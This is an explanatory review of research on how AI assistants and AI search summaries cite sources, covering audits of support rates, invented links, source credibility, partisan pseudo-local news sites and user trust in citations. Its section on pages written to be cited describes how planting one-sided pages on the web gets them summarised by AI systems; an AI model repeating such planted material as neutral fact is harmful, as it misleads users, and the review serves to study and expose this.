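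For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a European Broadcasting Union study led by the BBC, journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rated about 3,000 answers from the consumer versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers and a serious sourcing problem in 31%. Gemini accounted for many of the serious sourcing problems, which appeared in 72% of its answers, compared with less than 25% for each of the other assistants.

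The journalists rated whole answers, so the study doesn't give the share of claims that the sources support. Its 31% covers answers with no source as well as answers with a wrong or misleading one. The prompts also included an instruction that most users wouldn't give, which was to use the participating broadcaster's reporting where possible.

NeevaAI has closed and the other products have all changed since, so the numbers describe these services only as they were from 2023 to 2025.

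### Two audits of Google's AI Overviews

AI Overviews are the summaries that Google puts above its search results. Google reports that more than 2 billion people see them. Two audits in early 2026 produced very different figures for how often the cited sources support the summaries.

For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches over 40 days and collected 7,583 overviews. A language model split the overviews into atomic claims and compared each claim with the text of the pages the overview cited. Of 98,020 claims, 11.0% lacked support. For about 7% of claims, no cited page mentioned the fact. A cited page contradicted another 2.7%, and for 1.4% the cited pages disagreed with each other. One overview said that the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, but a page it cited said that the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.

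Oumi, a company that offers tools for building AI models, did the other audit at the request of *The New York Times*. It used SimpleQA, a set of more than 4,000 short factual questions from OpenAI. In the most recent round, 91% of the overviews answered the question correctly, but the sources supported only 67% of the claims. The 91% covers only the fact the question asked for, while the 67% covers everything the overview said, so an overview can give the right year and still add details that its sources don't contain.

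| | Xu and colleagues | Oumi |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Trending searches | SimpleQA |
| Latest data | March and April 2026 | February 2026 |
| Source text | Whole pages, but no social media | Only the fragments the links pointed to |
| Unit checked | Atomic claims | Sentences |
| LLM judge | Grok 4.1 Fast | HallOumi++, its own model |
| Overviews with a correct answer | Not measured | 91% |
| Claims supported | 89.0% | 67% |
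| Overviews with full support | 41.9% | At least 39% |

The amount of text each audit checked is one likely reason for the gap. Links in an overview often jump to a highlighted passage, and Oumi compared each overview only with those passages. If the highlighted sentence gives a museum's opening date and the next paragraph names its founder, a claim about the founder would pass in Xu and colleagues' audit and fail in Oumi's. Oumi acknowledges that Google may use text outside the highlighted passages.

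The questions also differed. SimpleQA contains only questions that at least one AI model failed during screening, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. Trending searches are often about events that many news sites have just covered, and half of those in Xu and colleagues' sample were about sport. A page that supports a claim about last night's game should be easier to find than one that supports a claim about an obscure date.

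A third possible reason is that the teams divided the text differently. Oumi describes checking whether the sources supported each sentence. If its 67% is a share of sentences, one unsupported detail was enough to fail a sentence with several supported ones. If sources supported each atomic claim 89% of the time, independently, a sentence with three claims would be fully supported about 70% of the time (0.89³) and a sentence with four about 63%, and Oumi's figure falls between these.

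The results for whole overviews fit this explanation. Oumi found that 39% were both correct and fully supported, and Xu and colleagues found that 41.9% were fully supported. Dividing an overview into smaller pieces changes the share of pieces that fail, but not whether the overview contains a failure. The close match could be a coincidence, since the two teams used different questions and read different amounts of text.

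Other choices had smaller or less certain effects. Xu and colleagues counted the 4.4% of claims with only vague support as supported. But they couldn't read social media pages, which made up 14% of the citations. If those pages supported every claim they might have supported, the unsupported share would fall from 11.0% to about 5.3%. Only 48% of claims on climate topics passed, mainly because weather forecasts changed before the researchers saved the cited pages. Neither team tried the other's method on its own overviews, so we can't tell how much of the 22-point gap each choice caused.

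Google spokesperson Ned Adriance said Oumi's audit had "serious holes" because SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't reflect what people search for, The Decoder reported. Oumi replied that Gemini models score within about three points of their original results on a version of SimpleQA that Google corrected. That largely answers the complaint about errors. Such errors could affect the 91% but not the 67%, because a wrong answer key doesn't change whether a source supports a sentence. Oumi's reply doesn't answer the complaint about unrealistic questions, which applies to both figures.

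Oumi also has a commercial interest in the result, since it built the judge, HallOumi++, and the post announcing the findings invites readers to build similar models on its platform. A manual check of 25 accurate overviews found few mistakes by the judge, but the sample was small, and outsiders couldn't rerun the audit because Oumi had not released the model. Xu and colleagues used a commercially available judge and had people check 100 of its verdicts, 98 of which were right. Only 20 of the checked verdicts were of clear support, the label the judge gave to 85% of all claims, so the check is weak evidence of how many unsupported claims the judge missed.

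Oumi's comparison of two versions of AI Overviews avoids some of these problems because it used the same questions and method each time. Google replaced Gemini 2 with Gemini 3 between the October 2025 and February 2026 rounds. The share of answers that were correct rose from 85% to 91%, but the share of correct answers without full support also rose, from 37% to 56%. If the newer overviews were longer, part of the second increase may reflect their length.

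### Why whole answers score worse than claims

A longer answer has more chances to include an unsupported claim. If sources support each claim with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that they support all n claims is

P(full support) = pⁿ

When sources support 89% of claims, about 56% of five-claim answers are fully supported, compared with 31% of ten-claim answers and 10% of twenty-claim answers. For 90% of ten-claim answers to be fully supported, sources would have to support about 99% of claims.

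In practice, claims don't fail independently. Xu and colleagues' overviews had 12.9 claims on average, and at that length the formula predicts that about 22% would be fully supported, roughly half the actual 41.9%. Part of the difference arises because overviews vary in length, and short ones are more likely to be fully supported. Unsupported claims also cluster. In 205 overviews, fewer than half of the claims had support, which concentrated many failures that would otherwise have been spread across more answers. The margin of error should therefore be calculated with the overview as the unit, not as if the 98,020 claims were independent.

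The two ways of scoring can rank services differently. Suppose one service gives five-claim answers with 89% of claims supported, and another gives fifteen-claim answers with 93% supported. The second is more reliable claim by claim, but under the formula 34% of its answers are fully supported, compared with 56% for the first.

Pooling all the claims has the opposite problem, because a few very long answers can dominate the result. Nguyen, Noorily and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Truth*, recorded the citations that ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews gave to mental health questions. In English, the median answer from each service had 10 to 12 citations, but ChatGPT's mean was 32. The ten longest citation lists all came from ChatGPT's answers to questions about medication or treatment guidelines. Pooling ChatGPT's citations would give those topics far more weight than the others.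 Calculating a rate for each answer and then averaging the rates gives every question equal weight.

Rates for individual statements are also easy to confuse with rates for whole responses. Xu and colleagues mention a 2025 evaluation in which 50% to 90% of "response statements" lacked full support. This appears to be SourceCheckup, whose range refers to whole responses. The share of unsupported statements was lower, at about 30% for GPT-4o with web search. Which rate matters depends on whether the reader wants to reuse a single fact or forward the whole response.

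### Citations in long research reports

Research agents' reports can cite dozens of pages, so checking them by hand takes a long time. In *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), Onweller, Lumer and colleagues at PwC automated the checking. They connected 14 models to their own search agent and drew questions from two existing benchmarks. Software extracted each cited sentence, downloaded its source and tested whether the link worked. LLM judges then decided whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence.

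| Model | Link works | Right topic | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A reader who clicked a few of these models' links would nearly always find a working page on the right subject, but the page would often lack the facts in the sentence that cited it. GPT-5.4 had the best score for links but was among the weaker models at citing pages that supported its claims.

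The scoring was strict, which probably lowered the figures in the last column. If a citation came at the end of a passage, the software applied it to the uncited sentences before it as well, though it may have applied only to the last one. The judge also checked each source separately, so a sentence that needed two sources could fail against both. The models' published success rates are all multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests that each model answered 30 questions rather than the 130 that the paper mentions. The figures are for models running in PwC's agent, not for the research products that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell.

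Onweller and colleagues also varied how many tool calls, such as searches, two of the models could make. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, the support rate fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The share of links that worked and the share that were on topic both stayed above 92%. Onweller and colleagues conclude that too much retrieved material makes it harder for a model to state facts accurately.

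That explanation is plausible, but the scoring could produce some of the decline. A report based on more searches may attach more sources to each sentence, and checking each one separately creates more chances to fail. A report based on two tool calls may leave out most of what the user asked for, which a support rate doesn't show. A fairer test would give the judge all of a sentence's sources together and measure how much of the question each report answered.

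*Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) found a lower failure rate in investment reports, where 10% to 20% of claims could not be verified from their citations. In one example, a report said that the UK competition authority closed its investigation of Amazon in February 2024, but the official page it cited gave the date as 3 November. In another, the report was right that Synopsys was buying Ansys for $35 billion, but the cited page had apparently never existed.

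Invented web addresses are easier to count than unsupported claims. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* tested links from ten models and research agents, most of them from 2025 or earlier. Between 5% and 18% of the links failed to open. The researchers counted a dead link as invented if the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, had no copy of it, and 3% to 13% of the links met that test. A dead link to a real page that the archive had missed would also count as invented.

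The researchers concluded that research agents invent links more often than models with ordinary search, at 10.7% compared with 4.8%. But they tested only two agents, and Google's supplied nearly three quarters of the agents' links. Google's agent invented 13.3% of its links, while OpenAI's invented 3.5%, which is below the average for ordinary search. Most of OpenAI's dead links led to pages that had once existed. The comparison is therefore better evidence about these two products than about research agents in general.

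Dead links are also easy to reduce. The researchers gave three models a tool that tests each address and looks it up in the archive, and let them replace the bad ones. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, and to below 1% for the other two. A much smaller model, GPT-5-nano, used the tool but kept proposing addresses that it had already flagged.

A report can be out of date even if its sources support every claim. Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DREAM*, point out that a check limited to the cited pages can't detect this, because an old page still supports an old claim. They also tested how well a widely used benchmark detects outdated information. They compared reports with information up to December 2025 and reports that stopped at January 2025, on 20 fast-changing subjects such as the legal status of TikTok in the United States. The benchmark scored the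 current reports 50.02 for comprehensiveness and the outdated ones 50.04. Their own system therefore also searches for new evidence on each claim, using neutral queries and ignoring the report's citations.

### The product and its programming interface

Many auditors use a company's programming interface because software can send it thousands of questions and receive the citations as data. Auditing the product itself takes more work. Xu and colleagues had software type each Google search one character at a time, with random pauses, to avoid looking like a bot. Nguyen and colleagues had seven people enter questions and record the sources by hand.

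ChatGPT and OpenAI's API can give very different citations for the same question. Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, put 401 questions to GPT-5.3 Instant three times through each. With search on, only 4% of the web addresses and 7% of the sites cited for a question appeared in both ChatGPT's and the API's answers. The questions were multiple-choice items about social bias and safety, many of which don't need a search, so overlap may be higher for ordinary research questions.

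Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, used more typical questions. They took 80 from a collection of real conversations, half in English and half in Chinese, and ran each one 20 times in ChatGPT and 20 times through the interface. They also collected Google's results for the same questions. The table shows how well these matched the pages and sites that ChatGPT cited with GPT-5.5 Instant:

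| Measure | Same page | Same site |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the interface's citations that ChatGPT also cited | 23.3% | 40.5% |
| Share of ChatGPT's citations that the interface also cited | 13.0% | 23.9% |
| Share of ChatGPT's citations that the interface found, cited or not | 22.5% | 38.1% |
| The same, with Google's results added | 26.2% | 48.7% |

An auditor who used the interface and Google together would therefore miss about three quarters of the pages ChatGPT cited. The match may be somewhat better for visible citations, because Jiang and colleagues also counted supporting pages that ChatGPT attaches to a citation but doesn't always display.

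ChatGPT doesn't retrieve exactly the same pages each time either. Of all the pages it retrieved for a question over 20 runs with GPT-5.5 Instant, 44.5% appeared in only one run. On average, two runs shared only 29% of their combined pages. Some of the mismatch with the interface is therefore ordinary variation between runs, which must also partly explain Encarnación and colleagues' 4%.

*What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) uses this kind of baseline and gets a more favourable result. The researchers sent 651 questions through the interfaces of OpenAI and Google and compared the citations with a collection of earlier answers. Of the pages the interfaces cited, 59% had appeared in the last 14 days of the collection. The collection repeated its own citations 65% of the time, so by that standard the interfaces matched it almost as well as another batch of collected answers would. The 59% isn't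 directly comparable with Jiang and colleagues' 23.3%, because the studies used different models and ways of counting. But a low match is hard to interpret without knowing how often the product matches itself.

In Nguyen and colleagues' audit, 14.5% of ChatGPT's answers across seven languages and 7.1% of Google's had no citations. An auditor who scores only answers with citations will overlook these.

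An audit should name the product's settings as well as the product. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 Instant sent an average of 1.45 search queries per answer, while GPT-5.4 Thinking, a slower mode, sent 11.8 on a smaller set of questions. ChatGPT also switched two of their sessions to a different model without notice, after 14 and 16 runs, so an auditor should record which model produced each answer.

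An interface audit can still measure the product's support rate accurately when overlap is low, because different pages can support their claims equally well. To check whether it does, an auditor can run a sample of the questions several times through each route and have the same judge score both sets. If the two support rates differ by more than the product's own rate varies between runs, the auditor shouldn't use the interface results to estimate the product's support rate.

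## Judging whether the cited source can be trusted

A source can support a claim and still be a poor reason to believe it. In one test, researchers asked Claude Haiku 4.5 why people should avoid exercise after giving blood. It cited the blog of Sweat, a fitness app, for a warning about dizziness, fatigue and bleeding. The blog does contain that warning, so it supports the claim, but a blood service would be a better authority for medical advice.

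Other claims are supported by the cited page but still mislead because the page is wrong or leaves something out. A journal may have retracted the study, a site that looks like a local newspaper may exist to promote one candidate, or a seller may describe a product accurately but omit its drawbacks. A checker that only compares the claim with the page will pass all of these claims.

### Scoring the source as well as the claim

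The blood-donation example comes from CiteTrace, a dataset that Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) present in *Verified Misguidance*. They took 11,200 question titles, 400 from each of 28 communities on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They chose subjects such as medicine, law, travel and programming, where good answers require expertise and businesses have a reason to influence the answers. The rates below therefore don't describe everyday questions.

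Between 26 March and 9 April 2026, the researchers put every question to ten models from five companies through their APIs. The 112,000 responses contained about 1.27 million citations. The researchers downloaded the cited pages and discarded unusable text, which left 761,495 citations to score.

A small OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, did all the judging. Each citation received three scores from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as a failure:

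- Purpose: the judge classified what the question asked for, such as a fact, instructions or an opinion, and what the page was for, such as informing, promoting or discussing. A fixed table turned each pair into a score.
- Source type: the judge classified the page's subject and its kind of publisher, and a second fixed table gave the score.
- Support: the judge compared the citing text with the page, from 1 for a claim that isn't there to 5 for full support.

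These are three of the ten rows in the table for source type:

| Subject of the page | Official body | Research paper | News | Wiki or forum | Blog or social media | Company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 5 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Programming and data | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Everyday life | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

Ten people with relevant expertise rated each row, and none of the table's scores was two or more points from their consensus.

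### What CiteTrace found

Of the citations, 30.6% failed the support check, 27.1% the source-type check, and 5.1% the purpose check. Only 0.42% failed all three, about as many as would be expected by chance. Another 19.8%, or about 150,000 citations, failed only on source type, so checking support alone would not have caught them.

Seo and colleagues describe the 30.6% as citations that distort their sources, but for most of these (24.5% of all citations), the judge couldn't find the claim in the source at all. The 30.6% also excludes citations that overstated the source (7.1%) or contradicted it (1.1%), because those levels score 4 and 3. The judge found full support for 61.2% of citations.

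| Model | Failed on support | Failed on source type | Cited official bodies | Cited blogs or social media | Responses with any failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.3% | 30.1% | 12.8% | 31.8% | 71.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.1% | 31.7% | 11.8% | 34.5% | 89.5% |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro | 18.0% | 31.5% | 13.3% | 36.2% | 79.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.0% | 33.5% | 13.3% | 33.3% | 82.7% |
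| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.1% | 30.1% | 12.3% | 32.9% | 94.0% |
| Sonar | 34.1% | 30.0% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 94.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 40.5% | 24.8% | 19.8% | 26.7% | 95.0% |
| GPT-5 | 42.3% | 8.0% | 41.8% | 5.3% | 84.7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 42.6% | 24.6% | 19.3% | 26.0% | 96.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 44.9% | 14.2% | 31.2% | 13.0% | 89.7% |

GPT-5 cited official bodies more than three times as often as Claude Haiku 4.5 did, but the judge failed much more often to find GPT-5's claims in the sources it cited. No model did well on both measures.

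The paper's abstract gives 96% as the highest share of users who encounter at least one misleading citation, but its introduction gives 90%. The results range from 71.3% to 96.1%, which matches the abstract's figure. These percentages measure the share of responses with at least one failed citation, not the share of users.

For pages on medicine, law and finance, 38.3% of citations failed on source type, compared with 21.1% for other subjects. The scoring table is stricter in these fields, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean the models chose their sources less carefully.

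Seo and colleagues also report that differences between providers explain 88% to 96% of the variance in the ten models' average citation-quality scores. Across individual citations, the choice of model explains only about 4% of the variation in source type and 9% in support. Switching provider can therefore raise the average, but knowing the provider gives little idea of whether a particular source is suitable. For example, on one question about futures contracts on stock-market volatility, 10 of the Claude models' 13 citations went to official or research pages, even though Claude's average for source type was among the worst.

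The researchers attribute the provider differences largely to each company's search system. Perplexity's two models fit this explanation, because the reasoning model cited sources that didn't support its claims about half as often as the ordinary one, but chose equally unsuitable sources. OpenAI's models fit it less well, because GPT-5 mini cited unsuitable types of sources almost twice as often as GPT-5, although both used the same search tool. A firmer answer would require giving different models the same search results.

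### How far to trust the scores

The difference in support between Claude and GPT-5 may come partly from how the researchers collected the citing text. For OpenAI, xAI and Perplexity, they took the two sentences before each citation marker. For Claude, they used a field named "cited_text", which in Anthropic's interface holds words copied from the source rather than Claude's own sentence. If the field held copied words here too, the judge was often comparing a page with an extract from the same page. The blood-donation example seems to be such a case, because its "cited sentence" repeats the blog almost word for word.

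Onweller and colleagues extracted sentences in the same way for every model and found a gap of only about 10 points between Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.2, a later version of GPT-5.

Some of the GPT-5 citations counted as failures may also be sound. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-5 wrote that about 99.4% of people infected with Covid-19 did not die, and cited a page from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The judge called this fabricated, and a search of the page for "99.4%" found nothing. But the page lists an estimated 921,000 deaths among 146.6 million infections, or 0.63%, which leaves about 99.4% who did not die. By Rashkin and colleagues' standard, the page supports the claim.

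The scores for source type don't depend on the citing text, so they avoid these two problems. But they do depend on GPT-4o-mini's labels for the page's subject and type of publisher. In a sample weighted towards rare cases, those labels matched the majority of three human annotators 83.5% of the time for subject and 83% for publisher. If the errors are independent, both labels are right about 69% of the time, though many mistakes won't turn a pass into a failure.

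The table also uses the subject of the page, not the subject of the question. The judge classed Sweat's post as medical, so it scored 1. If the judge had classed it as everyday life, which includes sport, it would have scored 4 as a source for the same medical question. The table scores kinds of publisher, so a specialist's blog scores no higher than a beginner's, and a retracted medical paper scores 5.

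The table for purpose is odder, scoring a promotional page 1 for a factual question and 3 for a comparison. A manufacturer's page would therefore fail as a source for a battery's capacity but pass as evidence that the battery is better than its rivals. This hardly affects the totals, since the judge classed only 2.5% of citations as promotional.

The researchers recovered only 58.3% of the cited pages, which accounted for 63.2% of citations. They describe their failure rates as lower bounds because they missed about two thirds of forum pages and more than half of blogs and social media. But a forum page about programming scores 5, and about a quarter of the missing pages were PDFs or similar files, which often come from research and official bodies, so the true failure rate for source type could be higher or lower than 27.1%.

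The best-supported result is that OpenAI's models cited official bodies and research much more often than the other models did in spring 2026. There is much weaker evidence that models must trade off citing good sources against using them accurately.

### Propaganda, retracted papers and AI-written pages

Another way to judge sources is to look up ratings of whole websites. Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, did this for 100 claims that fact-checkers had already examined. They phrased each claim in six ways, some as if from a user who wanted to check it and others as if from a user who believed it. They looked up the cited sites in the ratings of Media Bias/Fact Check, which grades news outlets.

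| Assistant | Citations to sites with low credibility | Conversations citing a disinformation site |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.3% | 14% |
| GPT-5 | 2.0% | 15% |
| Qwen Chat | 1.1% | 4% |
| Perplexity | 0.7% | 3.5% |

GPT-5 averaged 20 sources per conversation, so even a small share of bad citations reached many more conversations. GPT-4o did worst on the war in Ukraine, where the researchers had chosen claims from Russian disinformation campaigns. The four assistants together cited about 130 disinformation sources on that topic, and roughly 75% had ties to Russian propaganda outlets. Users who believed the claim got slightly more bad sources from the two OpenAI models, but the difference was within the margin of error.

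These rates cover the second half of 2025 and may understate the problem. The claims were already well documented, so it was easy to find a fact-check to cite. The rates also exclude sites without a rating, so a propaganda site too new to have one isn't counted.

A rating for a whole site or journal doesn't show whether one of its papers has been retracted. *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, May 2026) tested nine free AI tools on the ten most cited retracted papers and five recent retractions. Two of the five questions asked for literature on the paper's topic, and the other three asked for a summary of the paper, whether it had been retracted, and why.

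Depending on the tool, the topic overviews included the retracted paper without a warning in 2 to 8 of the 15 cases. ChatGPT 5 did best overall, answering all five questions perfectly for 8 papers. Consensus, SciSpace and ScienceOS, which are sold for research, didn't do this for any paper. The sample is small, 13 of the papers were medical, and the tests date from mid-2025. A tool also got credit for leaving a retracted paper out of an overview, even if it hadn't recognised the retraction, so the tools may have recognised fewer retractions than these results suggest.

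Some cited pages are AI-generated. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (Zhen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) audited four generative search engines and found that about 16% of the cited sources were AI-generated. A figure like this depends on how reliably AI text can be told from human writing. If the detection method wrongly flagged 5% of human-written pages, those pages would make up more than a quarter of the 16%. An AI-written page isn't necessarily wrong, but if a model wrote it from memory, the citation leads to another model's unsourced answer.

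### Pages written to be cited

Companies have long adapted their pages to rank well in search engines. A newer practice, called generative engine optimization, is adapting them so that AI systems find, cite and repeat them. Much of it is ordinary marketing, such as making a page relevant to customers' questions.

Zhen and colleagues, who work for a company's research institute in Beijing, put 614 questions to four Chinese AI assistants to find what predicts whether an answer mentions a brand. Only 8.3% of the brands in the cited material appeared in the answers. The best predictor was how many different sources mentioned the brand. Well-known brands appear in more sources, so this doesn't prove that repetition causes a mention. But a reader or a model can easily treat repetition as independent agreement, even when one organisation runs all the sites.

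Someone can get a false or one-sided page into an AI system's answers just by publishing it on the public web, which the system searches. On a narrow question, such as one about a local election, the system may find few other pages. The model then summarises the page in the same neutral tone it uses for other sources, and the reader sees what looks like the name of a newspaper.

In a case from the 2026 US midterm elections, reporters asked ChatGPT which House candidates in Michigan's 4th district cared about affordability (Huo, 2026, *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, NPR). ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first, saying he had the "Most detailed published affordability plan", and cited the Kalamazoo Beacon. The site's code describes it as a local news outlet, but all 16 of its stories were about McCann.

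A site that covers only one candidate can't support the claim that McCann's plan was the most detailed, even if the claim is true and the site describes the plan accurately. The Beacon was one of ten such sites, each promoting a different Democrat, within a larger group of 37. ChatGPT cited sites in the group in 19 of NPR's test responses, about half. NPR couldn't find out who ran the sites, and the campaign arm of the House Democrats denied involvement. Huo also found that Google's products avoided promoting the sites, which suggests that a search system can filter out at least some of them.

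A month earlier, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, had published a broader audit in *POLITICO Magazine*. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that NewsGuard's analysts gave seven chatbots election prompts involving six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites that resemble local news. Of the 168 answers, 48.2% cited at least one partisan site, and only one answer identified a cited site as partisan. Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published much more often.

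The rates ranged from 29.2% for Grok to 70.8% for ChatGPT, but these are only 7 and 17 answers out of 24. Because the prompts involved sites chosen in advance, the 48.2% doesn't show how often ordinary election questions lead to partisan sites. NewsGuard also sells a browser extension that shows its ratings inside chatbots, so it has an interest in the finding. The lack of warnings is the stronger result, since it held for nearly every answer that cited such a site.

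### The same errors in a model's memory

Answering from memory avoids some of this exposure, since sites created after training can't affect the answer and a few obscure pages are unlikely to change the model's weights much.

Answering from memory is more vulnerable than search to errors that many people have repeated. For example, a model may have read thousands of pages that relied on the ten most cited retracted papers and far fewer that mention the retractions. Labenbacher and colleagues point out that developers can't remove retracted information from a trained model, and therefore recommend checking the answer against a database of retractions after the model writes it. With search, a company can drop a bad page from its index, and a journal can put a retraction notice on the paper's page.

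Search-augmented models still draw on memory, so their users are exposed to errors from both retrieval and memory. Zhen and colleagues found that about 13% of the brand mentions in these models' answers matched none of the pages cited at the time, and some of those mentions may have come from memory. Labenbacher and colleagues couldn't tell whether their tools had failed to retrieve the retraction notices or had misjudged what they found.

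### Grading a source for a question

A reader can grade a source in a few minutes:

1. Decide what the claim needs. A number needs whoever measured it, a legal rule needs the law or the regulator, and a comparison needs someone who examined all the options.
2. Find out who publishes the page and who pays for it. Look for this outside the site, because a site's description of itself may be false. Then read a few other articles. On the Kalamazoo Beacon, the list of headlines would have been enough.
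3. Ask what the publisher gains if readers believe the claim. An interest doesn't make the claim false, but it calls for a second source.
4. Check the date and look for corrections. For a research paper, search for the title in PubMed or the Retraction Watch database.
5. Trace the claim to its origin. Ten pages that repeat one press release count as one source. For a local question, include sources in the local language, since chatbots often favour English ones.
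6. Grade the source as good enough alone, usable with a second source, or unsuitable. Be stricter when a mistake could affect someone's health, money or legal position.

The grade applies to the source and the question together, so the same page can be good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another:

| Source | Good evidence of | Poor evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| A manufacturer's product page | The battery's stated capacity | Whether the battery outlasts its rivals |
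| A candidate's campaign site | What the candidate promises | Which candidate has the best plan |
| A programming forum | How other users fixed an error message | Whether a software licence allows commercial use |
| A retracted medical paper | What its authors originally reported | Whether the treatment works |

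## What readers do with citations

Readers have to open a source to judge its quality or check a claim against it, and most don't. The best evidence on this comes from records of what people click.

### How often people click

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* uses web browsing data from March 2025, recorded with the consent of 900 US adults. Researchers reran the 68,879 different Google searches these adults had made, and 18% of the searches produced an AI summary. When a results page had a summary, people clicked a link cited in it on 1% of visits and an ordinary search result on 8%. They clicked an ordinary result on 15% of visits to pages without a summary.

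The 1% may be slightly low, because the researchers could match only the first three links in each summary. The gap between 8% and 15% doesn't prove that summaries reduce clicks, because Google shows summaries more often for questions and long searches, which people may treat differently from short ones.

In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) avoided this problem with a randomised experiment. In January 2026 they recruited 1,065 people in the United States who used Google in Chrome on a desktop computer, and had them use a browser extension for two weeks. For 374 of them, the extension removed AI Overviews and moved the other results up to fill the space. Another 396 saw Google's usual pages. More than 95% of people in these two groups noticed no change or weren't sure.

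| Type of search | Clicks per search, overviews shown | Clicks per search, overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Google produced an overview | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| The overview was at the top of the page | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| The overview was lower down | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Google produced no overview | 0.63 | 0.66 |

When Google produced an overview, showing it cut clicks by 38% and raised the share of searches that led to no outside site from 54% to 72%. Clicks barely differed for the searches in the last row, where the extension had no overview to remove, which supports the result. Agarwal and Sen put the reduction in clicks at 39.8% in a later summary of the work.

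The table counts "organic" clicks, meaning unpaid clicks to outside sites from anywhere on the page, including the overview's own citations. The 38% loss therefore already takes citation clicks into account. Agarwal and Sen report that cited links drew about 8% of all clicks. If that means 8% of the 0.38 clicks per search, people clicked a citation about three times in every 100 searches with an overview, which is still rare but more often than in Pew's data.

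The other 295 people used AI Mode, Google's conversational search. They clicked through to outside sites 0.36 times per conversation, compared with 0.52 times per search for people who saw Google's usual pages. Many people left this group early, so the comparison is weak evidence.

Clicks are only a rough measure of checking. Some people click to read more, and others don't click because they already know enough to judge the answer. Neither study recorded why people clicked. Hiding the overviews made no difference to how satisfied people were with Google or how easily they felt they found information, but Agarwal and Sen didn't test whether people got the right answers.

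Fewer clicks also mean less income for the sites that supply the information. Xu and colleagues found display advertising on at least half of the pages that AI Overviews cited, and sites earn nothing from those adverts when a reader stays on Google.

### Whether citations raise trust

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions each and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. (This is a different Ding from the one who tested automatic scorers.) ChatGPT wrote the answers, which were shown with zero, one or five citations. For some people, the citations were links from a Google search for the answer's text. For others, they were random links from earlier participants' questions.

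Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five could be due to chance.

The paper's figures give little support to the claim in its abstract that trust rose even when the citations were random. Relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points over no citations, and random ones scored 0.27 points below relevant ones. Random citations therefore raised trust by only about 0.13 points, which could easily be chance. The analysis also treated the ten ratings from each person as independent, which makes every result look more certain than it is.

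Ding and colleagues counted a citation as checked if a participant moved the mouse over its number, which showed its web address. By this generous standard, people checked citations in 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them (9.8%). They gave lower ratings to the answers they checked, probably in part because doubt prompts people to check. Answers whose random citations people had checked had an average rating of 7.55, no better than answers without citations. But seeing an irrelevant address didn't make people trust the chatbot's later answers less.

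A much larger experiment, reported in *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025), found a smaller effect. In it, 4,927 US adults saw search results for nine questions on subjects such as gun control and vaccines. Everyone saw the same text from Google's AI Overviews, but one group also received clickable references. The references raised trust by 0.09 points on a 7-point scale, and willingness to share the answer by 0.12 points.

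Within that group, the researchers replaced one link in some answers with either a broken link or a link to an irrelevant page. The broken link lowered trust by 0.02 points and the irrelevant one by 0.01, and either change could be due to chance. Li and Aral conclude that references raise trust even when they are invalid. The evidence for this is weaker for irrelevant links than for broken ones, because the margin of error for irrelevant links was about 0.13 points. That is more than the whole gain from adding references, so the test could have missed a real loss of trust.

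One of the Google answers was wrong. It was supposed to list government policies against inflation, but it included higher spending and lower taxes, which are remedies for deflation. It cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". People who saw the references trusted this answer more than people who didn't see them, although the references should have helped them notice the mistake.

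People spent an average of about six seconds longer on each question when they had references. That is enough time to look at a link, but rarely enough to read the linked page.

### Which cited answers people prefer

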